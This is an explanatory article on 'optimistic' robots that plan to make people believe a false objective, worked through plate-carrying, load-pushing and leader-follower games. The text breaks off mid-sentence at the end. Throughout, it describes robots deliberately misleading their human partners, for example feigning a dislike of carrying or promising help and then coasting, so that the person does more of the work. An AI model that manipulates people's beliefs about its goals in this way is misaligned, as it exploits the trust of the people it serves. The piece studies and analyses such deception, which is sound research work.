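# Optimistic robots: teaching a person a chosen objective, and exploiting false beliefs about the robot

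## What is the setting, and where does the idea come from?

In research on how people and robots work together, an optimistic robot plans as if it could make a person believe anything about its objective. It picks the belief that would lead the person to behave most usefully, then pursues its actual objective. The idea comes from robotics and uses tools from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

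Suppose a person and a robot are setting a table. The person asks the robot to bring two plates from the kitchen, and it brings one. The person concludes that carrying two is hard for the robot and goes to get the other. The robot could have carried both, but it brought one so that the person would think carrying plates is hard for it and do some of the carrying. It misled the person without saying anything, only through the number of plates it carried.

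The example comes from *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a paper by two Stanford roboticists for the robotics conference IROS. They had a benign use in mind. People can come to rely too much on assistive robots, and a rehabilitation robot that does too much of the work defeats the purpose of the exercise, so a robot that gets its user to do more could be useful. The mathematics applies whether or not the designer's intentions are good.

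### Two agents and a hidden objective

Losey and Sadigh treat the pair as players in a game that runs for a fixed number of steps. A state, x, describes the world they share, such as how many plates are on the table. At each step the robot picks an action u_r and the person picks an action u_h, both at the same moment, and the two actions together produce the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_r(t), u_h(t))

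Each player also collects a reward, set by a reward function. This is a rule that scores a situation and the actions taken in it, with higher scores for what the agent prefers. A commuter who pays for a taxi in the rain but walks when it is dry is trading money against comfort by some such rule, even if they have never put a number on either. The robot's reward function is r_r(x, u_r, u_h, θ_r) and the person's is r_h(x, u_r, u_h, θ_h). The reward parameters θ_r and θ_h are each one or more numbers that determine what the agent wants, such as how much it dislikes effort. Each player tries to maximize its own total reward over the whole game. The players may want different things. In the plate story, both would like a full table, but each would rather the other did the walking.

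The players also differ in what they know. The robot knows both θ_r and θ_h. The person knows only θ_h.

θ_r, the robot's objective, does not appear in the person's own reward. It matters to the person only because it helps them predict what the robot will do, and their own best action depends on that. So a robot that shifts the person's estimate of θ_r can change what the person does without changing what the person wants.

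That estimate takes the form of a belief, a spread of probabilities over the values that θ_r might have, in the way that a host might think it fifty-fifty whether a new guest likes spicy food. Losey and Sadigh assume that the person starts out knowing how common the different values are. Each robot action then moves the belief by Bayes' rule. The person takes the old probability of each candidate value, multiplies it by the probability that a robot with that value would have acted as this one just did, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

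new b(θ_r) ∝ old b(θ_r) × P(u_r | θ_r, everything seen so far)

Suppose that a guest who likes spicy food leaves half the curry one time in ten, and a guest who dislikes it does so nine times in ten. A host who starts at even odds and then sees a half-eaten curry should be 90 percent confident that the guest dislikes spicy food. But that conclusion is only as reliable as the two likelihoods. If this guest had a large lunch, or wants the host to cook something else next time, the host can calculate correctly and still be wrong. A misleading robot exploits the same kind of error by behaving in a way that the person's likelihoods do not account for, without interfering with the person's arithmetic.

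Two more terms complete the kit. A best response is the action that gives an agent the most reward, given what it expects the other to do: if a friend is sure to bring dessert, bring wine. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans in which each is a best response to the other. Where everybody drives on the right, no driver gains by moving to the left. In symbols, write p_r and p_h for the two plans and R_r and R_h for the total rewards. The pair is an equilibrium if

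p_r gives the highest R_r(p_r, p_h; θ_r) of any robot plan, with p_h fixed, and

p_h gives the highest R_h(p_r, p_h; θ_h) of any human plan, with p_r fixed.

Driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so a game can have several. Losey and Sadigh assume that at least one exists and that both players settle on the same one, and they list this as a limitation of their work. The larger difficulty is that the person needs θ_r to work out p_r but doesn't know θ_r. The robot therefore has to decide how a person without that knowledge will behave.

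### Four models of the person

Losey and Sadigh work out four answers. Each gives the robot its best plan if the person really is as the model describes.

- The person is already informed. A conservative robot plans as if the person knew its true objective, follows the Nash equilibrium, and so never exploits their uncertainty.
- The person is teachable at will. An optimistic robot plans as if it could make the person believe any taught objective, θ̃, true or false.
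- The person is rational. A rational human learns from the robot's actions while knowing that the robot may choose them to shape what they believe.
- The person is trusting. A trusting human learns from the robot's actions too, but assumes that they are not chosen to influence anyone.

Neither the conservative nor the optimistic robot models how the person learns. The conservative robot assumes the person has nothing left to learn, and the optimistic robot assumes the person will come to hold whatever belief it picks for them. The rational and trusting models include learning, but differ in whether the person is suspicious of the robot's motives. A rational human who saw the single plate would ask whether the robot had brought only one in order to get help, while a trusting human would go to the kitchen without wondering why.

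There are good reasons not to rely on the rational model, which treats a person as someone who solves the whole game. Dragan (2017) gave three in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*. The computation is intractable. When the two rewards differ, there will be many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. Even without those problems, the model would poorly describe how people make decisions in everyday tasks. Losey and Sadigh likewise propose the trusting human as a simpler alternative because real people are not completely rational.

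### Why people read actions as evidence

Leaving a plate behind helps the robot only if the person who sees it infers something from that one plate. Losey and Sadigh take this premise from psychology, in particular from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). A planner starts with a goal and chooses actions that serve it. Baker and colleagues proposed that observers reverse this process by assuming that the other agent acts more or less efficiently and asking which goal would make the observed action sensible. Formally, this is the same Bayesian update as above, with goals in place of reward parameters.

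In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was. In some versions, the dot had to go around a solid wall. As it did, people rated A and B about equally likely, because the path was close to the shortest route to either. In other versions, the wall had a gap. When the dot took the same path around the wall, people rated B much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. They were comparing the dot's path with one it could have taken but didn't. The person at the table reasons the same way about the plate that did not arrive.

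Baker and colleagues cite evidence that the habit starts early, with six-month-old infants already interpreting simple human motions as directed at goals. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe the expectation behind it, that agents will get as much reward as they can for as little effort as possible. They say that by the age of five, people use this expectation to work out what others believe and want. In the plate story, the expectation about effort leads people to infer that an agent that wants plates on the table but brings fewer than it could must find them hard to carry.

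How far this applies to robots is less certain. Baker and colleagues told their participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, each moving toward a goal. The experiment therefore shows how people reason about something they already believe is a purposeful agent, but not whether they see robots that way. Many studies address that second question, but they are hard to combine. In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a systematic review, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke found that studies vary considerably even in how they describe the phenomenon.

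*The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) argues that experiments on how people see robots mostly test whether people credit the machine with a mind, and neglect whether they expect it to act rationally on the beliefs and desires they credit it with. For example, someone may say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and still suppose that it moves by fixed routines, sensible or not. That person might look at the single plate and decide that the robot has a rule about plates, or a fault. They might fetch the second plate, but they would have concluded nothing about how much the robot dislikes carrying, and a robot that counted on such a conclusion would have a wrong model of them. The formal setting has the assumption of rationality built in.

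### The usual problem, turned round

In much of the work that led to this idea, the robot, rather than the person, has to learn the objective. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method, infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game in which both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward parameter. If the person wants coffee, the robot should come to want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

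Because the person and the robot share a reward, each has a reason to inform the other. The person may accept a worse result on one action because it teaches the robot more, for example by stopping to show it where the spare coffee is. A person who misled the robot about what they wanted would only get a worse result themselves.

Losey and Sadigh changed two things about this setup. The robot now knows something the person doesn't, and the two no longer need to want the same thing. The second change gives the robot a motive to mislead. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), which made only the first change, helps to show why. Its robot knew all the payoffs, and the person learned them from what the robot did. The robot helped to clear a table, and one of the bottles was too heavy for it. Sometimes its best plan was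 to try that bottle early and fail on purpose, so that the person would learn its limits and empty the bottle in later rounds. The robot was choosing an action for its effect on the person's beliefs. But the two shared the same payoff, and the person always picked the best action they knew of, so a false belief could never earn the robot more than a true one.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, also swapped the roles, again with honest intent. They wanted passengers to be able to predict a self-driving car. A car that changes into an empty lane reveals little about its priorities, but one that speeds up to cut in ahead of another car shows that it puts efficiency above caution. Their method searched for the traffic situations in which the car's ordinary best driving would tell an observer the most about its true reward parameters. It chose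 which examples to show without changing how the car drove. In tests with people, examples chosen under one of their models of approximate inference taught significantly better than examples chosen for a learner who makes exact inferences, which suggests that a robot needs a decent model of how people learn, whether it is meant to inform them or mislead them.

In both the driving work and the wider programme that Dragan summarised the same year, the designers wrote communication into the robot's objective. The robot chose the action that would most increase the probability the person assigned to its true θ_r. If the true value is replaced with a false one, the same calculation finds the action that best plants the false belief, though this was not Dragan's aim. She regarded the explicit instruction to communicate as a stopgap, and hoped that a robot that understood how its actions affect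 people's beliefs, and how those beliefs affect people's actions, would start to communicate because doing so served its own reward.

Losey and Sadigh built a robot of that kind, and communication did emerge, though it was not always truthful. When the robot's objective differed from the person's, being truthful about it was sometimes a worse plan than misleading the person. Other researchers had already programmed robots to move deceptively, but this robot deceives without being told to, because a misled person carries more of the plates.

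## How does an optimistic robot choose the objective it wants the person to believe?

An optimistic robot predicts how the person would act if they believed it had each possible objective, then teaches the one whose predicted response best serves its real objective. Similarly, a buyer at a flea market might consider what the seller would charge a student and what he would charge a collector, then present herself as whichever would get the lower price.

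Losey and Sadigh write the plan as a pair of conditions that look much like those for a Nash equilibrium. With p_r and p_h again standing for the two plans, and R_r and R_h for the total rewards:

p_h gives the highest R_h(p_r^N(θ̃), p_h; θ_h) of any human plan, and

p_r gives the highest R_r(p_r, p_h; θ_r) of any robot plan, with p_h fixed.

The new symbol, p_r^N(θ̃), is the plan that a conservative robot would follow if its objective really were θ̃. The person responds to this imaginary robot. The real robot then responds to the person, and it scores the result by its true objective, θ_r. As a procedure:

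1. Take a candidate θ̃ and solve the game as if θ̃ were the robot's true objective and both players knew it.
2. Keep the person's half of the solution, which is what they would do if they believed θ̃.
3. Find the robot's best response to that behaviour under its true θ_r, and note the total reward.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and teach the one with the highest total.

Losey and Sadigh say that the robot picks θ̃ but don't write out how it compares candidates. Because the robot maximizes its reward, its only reason to prefer one θ̃ to another is the reward it would get.

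The candidates normally include the true θ_r, and trying it reproduces the conservative plan. So an optimistic robot never does worse than a conservative one by its own estimate, and it has a reason to mislead only if some false θ̃ scores higher than θ_r.

### The plate game, worked through

Losey and Sadigh turn the table-setting story into a game small enough to solve by hand. It starts with an empty table and lasts two steps. At each step, the robot and the person can each bring zero, one or two plates. At the end, each gets one point for every plate on the table, whoever carried it. Whoever carries u plates in one step loses θu² points. If both carry at the same step, both lose so many points that in practice only one of them carries at a time. In their worked example, θ is 0.2 for the robot (θ_r) and 0.25 for the person (θ_h).

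The cost grows with the square of the load, so one plate costs θ and two plates cost 4θ, which means the second plate adds 3θ. Each plate earns one point. If the other player stays put, the first plate is worth carrying when θ is below 1, and the second when 3θ is below 1, or θ is below 1/3. An agent with θ below 1/3 therefore brings two plates, an agent with θ between 1/3 and 1 brings one, and an agent with θ above 1 brings none.

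Both players here are under 1/3, so either would bring two plates if the other did not carry. The game therefore has several equilibria, because either player could be the carrier at each step. The idle player would set off the penalty by joining in, and the carrier would lose points by stopping. Losey and Sadigh assume that the players then settle on the equilibrium where the robot does all the carrying. The conservative robot therefore brings two plates and then two more. It loses 0.8 points each time and ends with 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, while the person gets the full 4.

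The optimistic robot considers other values of θ̃ that the person could believe. If they believed in a θ̃ below 1/3, they would still expect the robot to carry, and the robot would still get 2.4 points. If they believed in a θ̃ above 1, they would expect the robot to bring nothing, so they would bring two plates at each step. The robot's best response would then be to stay idle, which gives it 4 points and the person 4 − 2 = 2. The robot cannot do better, since the table can hold at most four plates by the end and the robot has no carrying cost. So it teaches a θ̃ above 1, which is more than five times its real dislike of carrying.

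Values between 1/3 and 1 are less dependable. A robot with such a value would bring one plate if the person stayed put but none if the person carried, so the result again depends on which equilibrium the person has in mind. Above 1, there is only one equilibrium.

Game theorists call this a second-level hypergame, because the two players are in effect playing different games and one of them knows it. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes a hypergame as a collection of games, one for each player's view of the situation. It is second-level when at least one player is aware that the others may see things differently. A pair of plans is an equilibrium of the hypergame if it is a Nash equilibrium in each of these games.

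By that definition, the optimistic outcome in the plate game is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium in the game the person believes in, and one of several that the real game already allowed. A person who found out halfway through that the robot's θ_r was only 0.2 would still do best to keep carrying, provided they expected the robot to stay idle.

This makes the plate game a less clear example of deception than it first appears. The false belief leads to the equilibrium that is best for the robot, but that equilibrium existed without the false belief. If Losey and Sadigh had assumed that the person carries whenever both the person and the robot could, the conservative robot would have earned 4 points honestly and had nothing to gain by lying.

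### Which responses are within reach

A taught objective affects the person's actions only by changing what they expect the robot to do, so the robot can get the person to take only actions that are a best response to something a robot might do. With θ_h at 0.25, the person brings two plates if they expect the robot to be idle and none if they expect it to carry, and no belief about the robot will make them bring exactly one.

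The robot also can't influence the person when the person's best action doesn't depend on the robot. If the plate game had no penalty for both carrying plates at the same time, the person and the robot would each bring two plates at every step, whatever the person believed about the robot, so teaching a false θ̃ would change nothing.

Within those limits, the robot's choice depends on how wide a range of objectives it can pretend to have. If θ̃ can represent any reward function, the robot can pretend to like a plan so much that it would follow it whatever the person does. The person then gives their best response to that plan, so the robot can bring about any behavior that is a best response to some robot plan. The range is much narrower in the plate game, where a single number represents the robot's dislike of carrying at both steps. To get the person to rest first and carry second, the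 robot would have to pass for one that tires after one trip. No single value of θ̃ describes such a robot, though two numbers, one for each step, could.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, studied a closely related problem in which one player commits to a strategy after learning what the other wants, and the other can fake any payoffs. They proved that the faker can bring about an outcome if and only if it gives the deceived player at least their safety payoff, the most that player can guarantee themselves whatever the other does. A player who expected less would switch to the safe strategy. The faker can bring about any outcome that meets this condition by pretending to have payoffs that would lead it to punish the deceived player for any other choice.

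In one example, which amounts to haggling, a seller demands a share x of a gain worth 1. The buyer can accept and keep 1 − x, or take another offer worth 0.1, which leaves the seller with nothing. A seller who knows this demands 0.9, and the buyer gets 0.1. But if the buyer always behaves as though the other offer were worth 0.99, the seller learns to demand only 0.01, just above their safety payoff of zero, and the buyer keeps 0.99.

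Birmpas and colleagues also showed that the faker can choose payoffs that leave only one equilibrium, and lose arbitrarily little by doing so. The plate-carrying robot gets the same benefit by teaching a θ̃ above 1, and it loses nothing.

Their buyer has to keep up the pretence, though, and reject any price that a person with a 0.99 offer would reject. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) calls this imitative manipulation. Losey and Sadigh's optimistic robot has no such restriction and can act out of character as soon as the person has committed to a response. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a player who convinces his opponent that he always plays rock can expect paper, so his best response is scissors. The opponent then loses a point, although choosing at random would have guaranteed an average of zero. The seller was protected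 from this kind of loss because the buyer had to stay in character.

The robot may be able to exploit a false belief only once. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) notes that a deceived player becomes aware of the misperception when the deceiver acts in a way that player considers irrational. The plate game happens to avoid this problem, because a robot whose θ really was above 1 would also sit idle.

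### The missing teaching step

The optimistic robot has no model of how people learn, so we have assumed so far that the person believes θ̃ from the start. But the person makes their first choice before seeing the robot do anything, so the robot can collect its 4 points only if the person believes before the game begins that it hates carrying plates. Losey and Sadigh acknowledge this, describing the optimistic robot as planning for the best possible case.

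They do not work out what happens when that case does not arise, but their rules let us calculate it under three assumptions. The person initially expects a robot with θ below 1/3, one idle step convinces them that θ is above 1, and the robot sticks to its plan throughout. In the first step, the robot sits idle while the person waits for it to bring the plates. In the second, the person gives up and brings two plates. The robot ends with 2 points, less than the 2.4 it would have earned by carrying honestly. The person ends with 2 − 1 = 1, compared with the 4 they would have had with a conservative robot. If the person instead takes the idle step for a fault and keeps waiting, nobody brings any plates and both get nothing.

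The plan can still be a reasonable gamble. Let q be the chance that the person holds the false belief at the start. If a person who doesn't hold it catches on after one step, the robot expects 4q + 2(1 − q) points, which is more than 2.4 when q is above 0.2. If that person never catches on, the robot expects 4q points, which is more than 2.4 only when q is above 0.6. The optimistic robot doesn't make this calculation, because it assumes q is 1.

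To do better, a robot has to plan the teaching as well. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, show how. Their method starts as the optimistic robot does, by solving the game for every possible θ. It then treats the other agent's current estimate of θ as part of the state of the world, alongside positions and speeds. Each action now has two effects for the planner to weigh, one on the world and one on the estimate. In the simplest version, the estimate changes by this rule:

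new estimate = old estimate − α × (slope of ½ × (action seen − action expected)²)

The slope is taken with respect to the estimate, and α sets how fast the person learns. The person compares what the robot did with what they expected it to do, and adjusts their estimate in the direction that makes the action less surprising. Given this rule and the starting estimate, a planner can calculate in advance how much reward a misleading action will lose and how far it will shift the estimate.

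Li and colleagues proved that such a planner can do strictly better than it would if everyone knew its objective. The result holds when costs are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and when some small change to the planner's equilibrium actions would lower its costs after accounting for the other agents' learning. They present the method as a way to demonstrate one's intent, but in the proof the planner gains by misleading the other agents. Those agents start with the correct estimate of its objective, and the planner's equilibrium actions are already its best response to agents who hold that estimate. Any further gain must therefore come from changing the estimate, which makes it wrong.

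In one simulation, two agents carried a table, and only the agent standing in for a human knew the right angle for it. The table began at about 35 degrees. When the right angle was about 17 degrees, the informed agent let its partner's belief improve more slowly than under a baseline that ignored the partner's learning, and still finished at lower cost. When the right angle was about 63 degrees, correcting the belief was worth the effort. The informed agent was not told to teach or mislead, and it corrected its partner only as far as this reduced its own costs.

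In the plate game, a robot that plans its teaching for a trusting human earns 2.8, which is more than it would earn by being honest but much less than the 4 that the optimistic robot expects.

### What the robot has to know

Even a person who fully believes θ̃ may not do what the robot predicts, because the robot also needs to know θ_h. Suppose it takes θ_h to be 0.25 when it is really 0.4. By the thresholds above, a person who believes θ̃ and expects no help will bring one plate at each step instead of two. The robot then gets 2 points, fewer than if it had carried the plates itself.

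The robot also has to know which equilibrium the person expects. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) gives a robot a way to infer this by watching. The robot computes many possible equilibria and gives more weight to those that fit how the people around it are moving. In simulation, this improved the robot's predictions and helped everyone do better on their own objectives.

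Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, did the same for a robot and a person picking up objects in a shared space. They hypothesized that social norms and personality determine which equilibrium people choose. With a simulated partner, their robot had less than half as many collisions as the best alternative.

This problem is harder for an optimistic robot. Watching a person can show which equilibrium they are playing now, but the robot needs to know which one they would play under a belief they do not yet hold. The robot can avoid having to predict this if it can teach an objective that leaves only one equilibrium.

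Finally, the robot has to be able to solve the game for every candidate θ̃. This is easy in some games where the state changes linearly and the rewards are quadratic, because the equilibrium can be a formula in θ, and one calculation then covers every candidate. Peters and colleagues note that for most other games, finding an equilibrium that holds against every possible change of plan is intractable. They, like Li and colleagues, replace the real game with a series of linear-quadratic approximations. This is fast enough for real use. Li and colleagues computed each action within a tenth of a second in a task where two robot arms lifted a pot. But such a method finds an equilibrium near where the search began, which may not be the one the person has in mind.

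## How does this differ from openly leading the person?

A robot that teaches a false objective gets the person to respond to a plan it has led them to expect. It could do this honestly by choosing a plan first, letting the person see it, and sticking to it. This would make the interaction a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to an action, taking into account how the follower will respond, and the follower sees the commitment and chooses the best response. For example, a large firm is the leader when it builds its factory before a small rival decides how much to produce. Birmpas and colleagues list other uses of the model, including placing security forces and studying competition among Bitcoin mining pools.

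In symbols, write BR(p) for the person's best response to a robot plan p. A leading robot chooses

the p that gives the highest R_r(p, BR(p); θ_r).

A robot that openly leads the person does not teach them an objective. The person does not need to know the robot's objective, because they can see what it is going to do.

In the setting of Losey and Sadigh, the robot and the person act at the same moment, so neither sees the other's choice first. To lead, the robot needs something that binds it to its choice, such as a speed limiter or a fixed program, and the person has to know about it. An announcement alone is not enough if the robot would later gain by doing something else.

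### Two moves each

Suppose a person can do a small job alone (L) or start a big job that needs two (R). The robot can help (A) or coast (B). Each cell gives the robot's payoff and then the person's.

| | Person does the small job (L) | Person starts the big job (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot helps (A) | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Robot coasts (B) | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The small job gives the person 1 point whatever the robot does, so 1 is their safety payoff. Once the person has started the big job, the robot earns 2 by coasting and only 1 by helping. A person who knows this does the small job, and the payoffs are (0, 1). The robot would have earned more by helping with the big job, but the person had no reason to count on its help.

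If the robot can commit openly to helping, the person starts the big job and the result is (1, 3), which is better for both. The commitment has to be binding because, once the person starts, the robot could double its payoff by coasting.

An optimistic robot teaches the person an objective under which helping is better for the robot than coasting. The person starts the big job expecting 3 points, but the robot coasts, so the robot gets 2 points and the person gets 0. The person would have done better to ignore the robot and take the safe 1 point. A promise to help would have the same result if the person believed it and the robot were free to break it.

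An open leader can also average more than 1 point if it can randomize its action, as the leaders in Birmpas and colleagues' model can. If the robot commits to helping with probability 1/3, the big job gives the person 3 × 1/3 = 1 point on average, the same as the small one, so they are willing to start it. The robot then averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 points. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, because the leader can make the follower prefer it too by helping very slightly more often.

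*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines non-deceptive play as following a fixed, publicly known mix of actions. By that definition, a robot that coasts two times out of three is unpredictable but not deceptive, as long as the odds are public. The paper's "deception bonus" is the amount the best deceptive play earns beyond the best publicly known mix. In one round of the big-job game, this bonus is 2 − 5/3 = 1/3. The deceptive robot earns a full point more than a leader that always helps, but an honest robot could gain 2/3 of that point by randomizing with public odds.

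### Keeping up the act, and dropping it

The deceptive robot gained by pretending to be helpful and then putting in little effort. A second game, in which effort can be any amount, shows how much a robot gains from a false objective when it has to keep acting as if that objective were real.

A robot and a person push a load once, at the same moment. The load needs a total push of 1. Their rewards are

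robot: −(1 − u_r − u_h)² − θ_r u_r²

person: −(1 − u_r − u_h)² − θ_h u_h²

Both lose points if the total is wrong, and each loses points for their own effort. Let θ be 1 for both. Setting the slope of each reward to zero gives the best responses:

u_r = (1 − u_h) / (1 + θ_r) and u_h = (1 − u_r) / (1 + θ_h)

So the person and the robot each supply half of what they expect the other to leave. If both know both objectives, each pushes 1/3 and gets −0.222.

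A robot that leads openly takes into account that the person will push half a unit more for every unit it withholds. Its reward becomes −((1 − u_r)/2)² − u_r², which is highest at u_r = 0.2. The person sees this and pushes 0.4. The robot gets −0.20, slightly better than before, and the person gets −0.32, which is much worse.

Now suppose the robot can't commit but can teach a false θ̃, and must then behave as a robot with that objective would. A person who believed θ̃ would expect the robot to push 1/(1 + 2θ̃). The robot can set this push anywhere between 0 and 1 by choosing θ̃, so it has the same options as the open leader. It again chooses to push 0.2, which it does by teaching θ̃ = 2. The person again pushes 0.4, and both rewards are the same as under the open lead.

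A robot that can stop pretending has no reason to limit θ̃ to 2. It teaches a θ̃ so large that the person expects almost no help and pushes 0.5. Then it gives its true best response, 0.25.

| | Robot's push | Person's push | Robot's reward | Person's reward | Person's best response to the robot's actual push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objectives known | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.222 | −0.222 | 0.333 |
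| Open lead | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.32 | 0.4 |
| θ̃ = 2, acted out | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.32 | 0.4 |
| θ̃ very large, then dropped | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.3125 | 0.375 |

Oddly, the person does slightly better when the robot stops pretending than when it leads openly. In the big-job game, the robot had an incentive to do less than the person expected. With the load, the robot gains by pushing more than the person expected once they have committed to a large push, and this helps them too. The person would still have done better knowing the truth from the start.

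### What a false objective is worth

The same comparison works for any game of this type. Recall that p_r^N(θ̃) is the plan a conservative robot would follow if its objective were θ̃. The robot's problem is then one of these:

- Open lead: choose p to maximize R_r(p, BR(p); θ_r).
- False objective, acted out: choose θ̃ to maximize R_r(p_r^N(θ̃), BR(p_r^N(θ̃)); θ_r).
- False objective, free to drop: choose θ̃ and p to maximize R_r(p, BR(p_r^N(θ̃)); θ_r).

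Acting out a false objective can't do better than leading openly, because the robot could have announced any plan that it acts out. The two do equally well if, for some θ̃, the leader's best plan is the one the person would expect from a robot with that objective. A robot that may drop the act does at least as well as one that must keep it up, because it can always choose to keep it up. So when such a θ̃ exists, a robot that may drop the act also does at least as well as one that leads openly.

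This holds only if the robot can convincingly pretend to have a wide enough range of objectives. If the person in the load-sharing game would never believe a θ̃ above 1.2, even a robot that is free to stop pretending gets only −0.209, which is worse than the open leader's −0.20. Lying does better than leading only once the person will believe a θ̃ of about 1.4. The person must also believe θ̃ before they act, and they must expect the same equilibrium that the robot's plan assumes. An open leader needs neither condition, since the person can see its plan.

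The comparison also has to allow randomness in both cases or in neither. Losey and Sadigh consider only plans without randomness. In the big-job game, a robot that acts out such a plan earns 1, while an open leader who may randomize earns 5/3.

We can tell the cases apart afterwards by checking whether the person's action is a best response to what the robot actually did. Under the open lead it is, since 0.4 is the best response to 0.2. It is also a best response when the robot keeps acting as if θ̃ = 2. When the robot stops doing so, the person has pushed 0.5 where 0.375 would have been best. Starting the big job isn't a best response either, because the best response to a coasting robot is the small job.

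The plate game passes the test because bringing two plates is the person's best response to an idle robot. A robot that could commit to carrying nothing would have collected the same 4 points without the person holding any false belief.

Passing the test also guarantees the person at least their safety payoff, because a best response to what the robot did earns at least as much as their safe action would have earned. Failing the test removes that guarantee, but the person may still get more than their safety payoff. In the load-sharing game, for example, the safety payoff is −0.5 if pushes range from 0 to 1, and the misled person gets −0.3125.

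The test compares actions, so it can't detect a false belief if the robot goes on to act as though that belief were true. The person who pushes 0.4 because they think θ_r is 2 is wrong about the robot, even though they could not have chosen a better action.

A leader can also deceive its followers while leading them. In *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider* (2026), the leader chooses an action and a parameter that the followers take to be true, then evaluates the pair under the real parameter. If the leader can't alter the parameter, the model reduces to a game with a fixed misperception. Without any such parameter, it is an ordinary leader-follower game. The paper also uses "optimistic" to describe a leader that expects an indifferent follower to favour it, a meaning unrelated to teaching beliefs.

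### How large the bonus can get

In the load-sharing game, lying earns the robot only 0.075 more than leading. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this advantage can be arbitrarily large in some games and zero in others. Their opponent learns by counting the other player's past actions. It assumes that the next action will follow the same frequencies, and picks whatever would have earned the most against that history.

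One of their examples amounts to a coin game in which each player shows heads or tails. The learner wins a point from the other player if the coins match and loses one if they differ, but it can also sit out for a tiny guaranteed gain. A player who announces a fair coin toss each round averages zero, while one who alternates heads and tails wins a point every second round for as long as the game lasts. When the learner has seen one side more often, it plays that side, and the alternating player shows the other and wins a point. The counts are then level, so the learner sits out the next round, and the pattern repeats.

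That player never states anything false, and the learner's counts are accurate. The learner's mistake is to assume that the past is a fair sample of the future. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) applies the same idea to a follower that learns from its own rewards. The leader first makes one response highly rewarding, then switches to a plan under which that response is no longer the follower's best. The follower keeps choosing it for a number of rounds that the leader can calculate. The title's "optimism" refers to the follower's learning rule, which rates uncertain options favorably. The paper does not claim that the leader can benefit from deception in every leader-follower game.

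Ahmadi and colleagues show that even approximating the most profitable deceptive sequence against a counting learner is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. This remains true when one player's gain is the other's loss. They also cite earlier work that identifies the learning rules a person could use so that a robot would gain no more by deceiving them than by leading them openly.

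### When the follower does the pretending

Follower deception reverses the roles. The leader tries to learn what the follower wants, and the follower has reason to mislead it. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. An agency protects two conservation areas from a poacher but can patrol only one at a time. The agency commits to a patrol schedule, and the poacher chooses where to strike. The poacher is one of two equally likely types, determined by black-market prices. Type A gains far more from an unguarded area 1 than from an unguarded area 2, while type B gains the same from either.

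If the agency knows the poacher is type A, it should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then gets an average payoff of 0 and the agency gets 0.5. If the agency knows the poacher is type B, it should split its time evenly, and both average 0. A type-A poacher therefore gains by behaving exactly like type B. The agency then splits its patrols evenly, and the poacher strikes area 1 for an average payoff of 1, while the agency's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.

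The agency can fix this without finding out who is lying. It shifts the even split very slightly so that a real type B prefers to strike area 2. Anyone posing as type B must then strike area 2 as well, and a type-A poacher would rather be honest than do that. This lowers the agency's payoff against real type-B poachers by 0.005 but raises its average payoff over both types from 0 to just under 0.25. Gan and colleagues prove that even roughly approximating the best such fix can be intractable.

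Gan and colleagues let the follower imitate one of a fixed list of types. When he can invent any payoffs, as in Birmpas and colleagues, there is no limit to how much lying can multiply his payoff. The haggling buyer described earlier raised his share about tenfold, and would have raised it about a hundredfold if his outside offer had been 0.01 instead of 0.1.

The follower gets the commitment he wants by threatening to punish every other one. A leader who tried enough commitments might detect a crude threat, because no real preferences would produce that pattern of answers. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that whenever crude threats could bring about an outcome, the follower can efficiently compute a consistent set of payoffs that could bring it about too, so checking for such patterns gives the leader little protection.

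Even so, the leader keeps her safety payoff. She is wrong about the follower's payoffs but predicts his behaviour correctly, so she gets the payoff she expected. When an optimistic robot stops pretending, the person is wrong about its behaviour as well, as when the person who started the big job expected 3 points and got 0.

In both directions, the deceiver has to know the other side's payoffs. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) studies a follower who knows both players' exact payoffs for every outcome and a leader who observes only her own rewards. The follower can steer the leader's learning toward an outcome he prefers.

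### Games that resist deception

Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, identified a class of games that are immune to one kind of deception. Their players don't know the formula for their own costs and have to feel their way. Each one wobbles its action slightly, at its own rhythm, and watches how its cost moves in step. A deceiver who learns the victim's rhythm adds the same wobble to its own action, and the victim then mistakes the deceiver's effect on its cost for its own. A victim with cost J should settle where its own slope, ∂J/∂x_victim, is zero. It settles instead where

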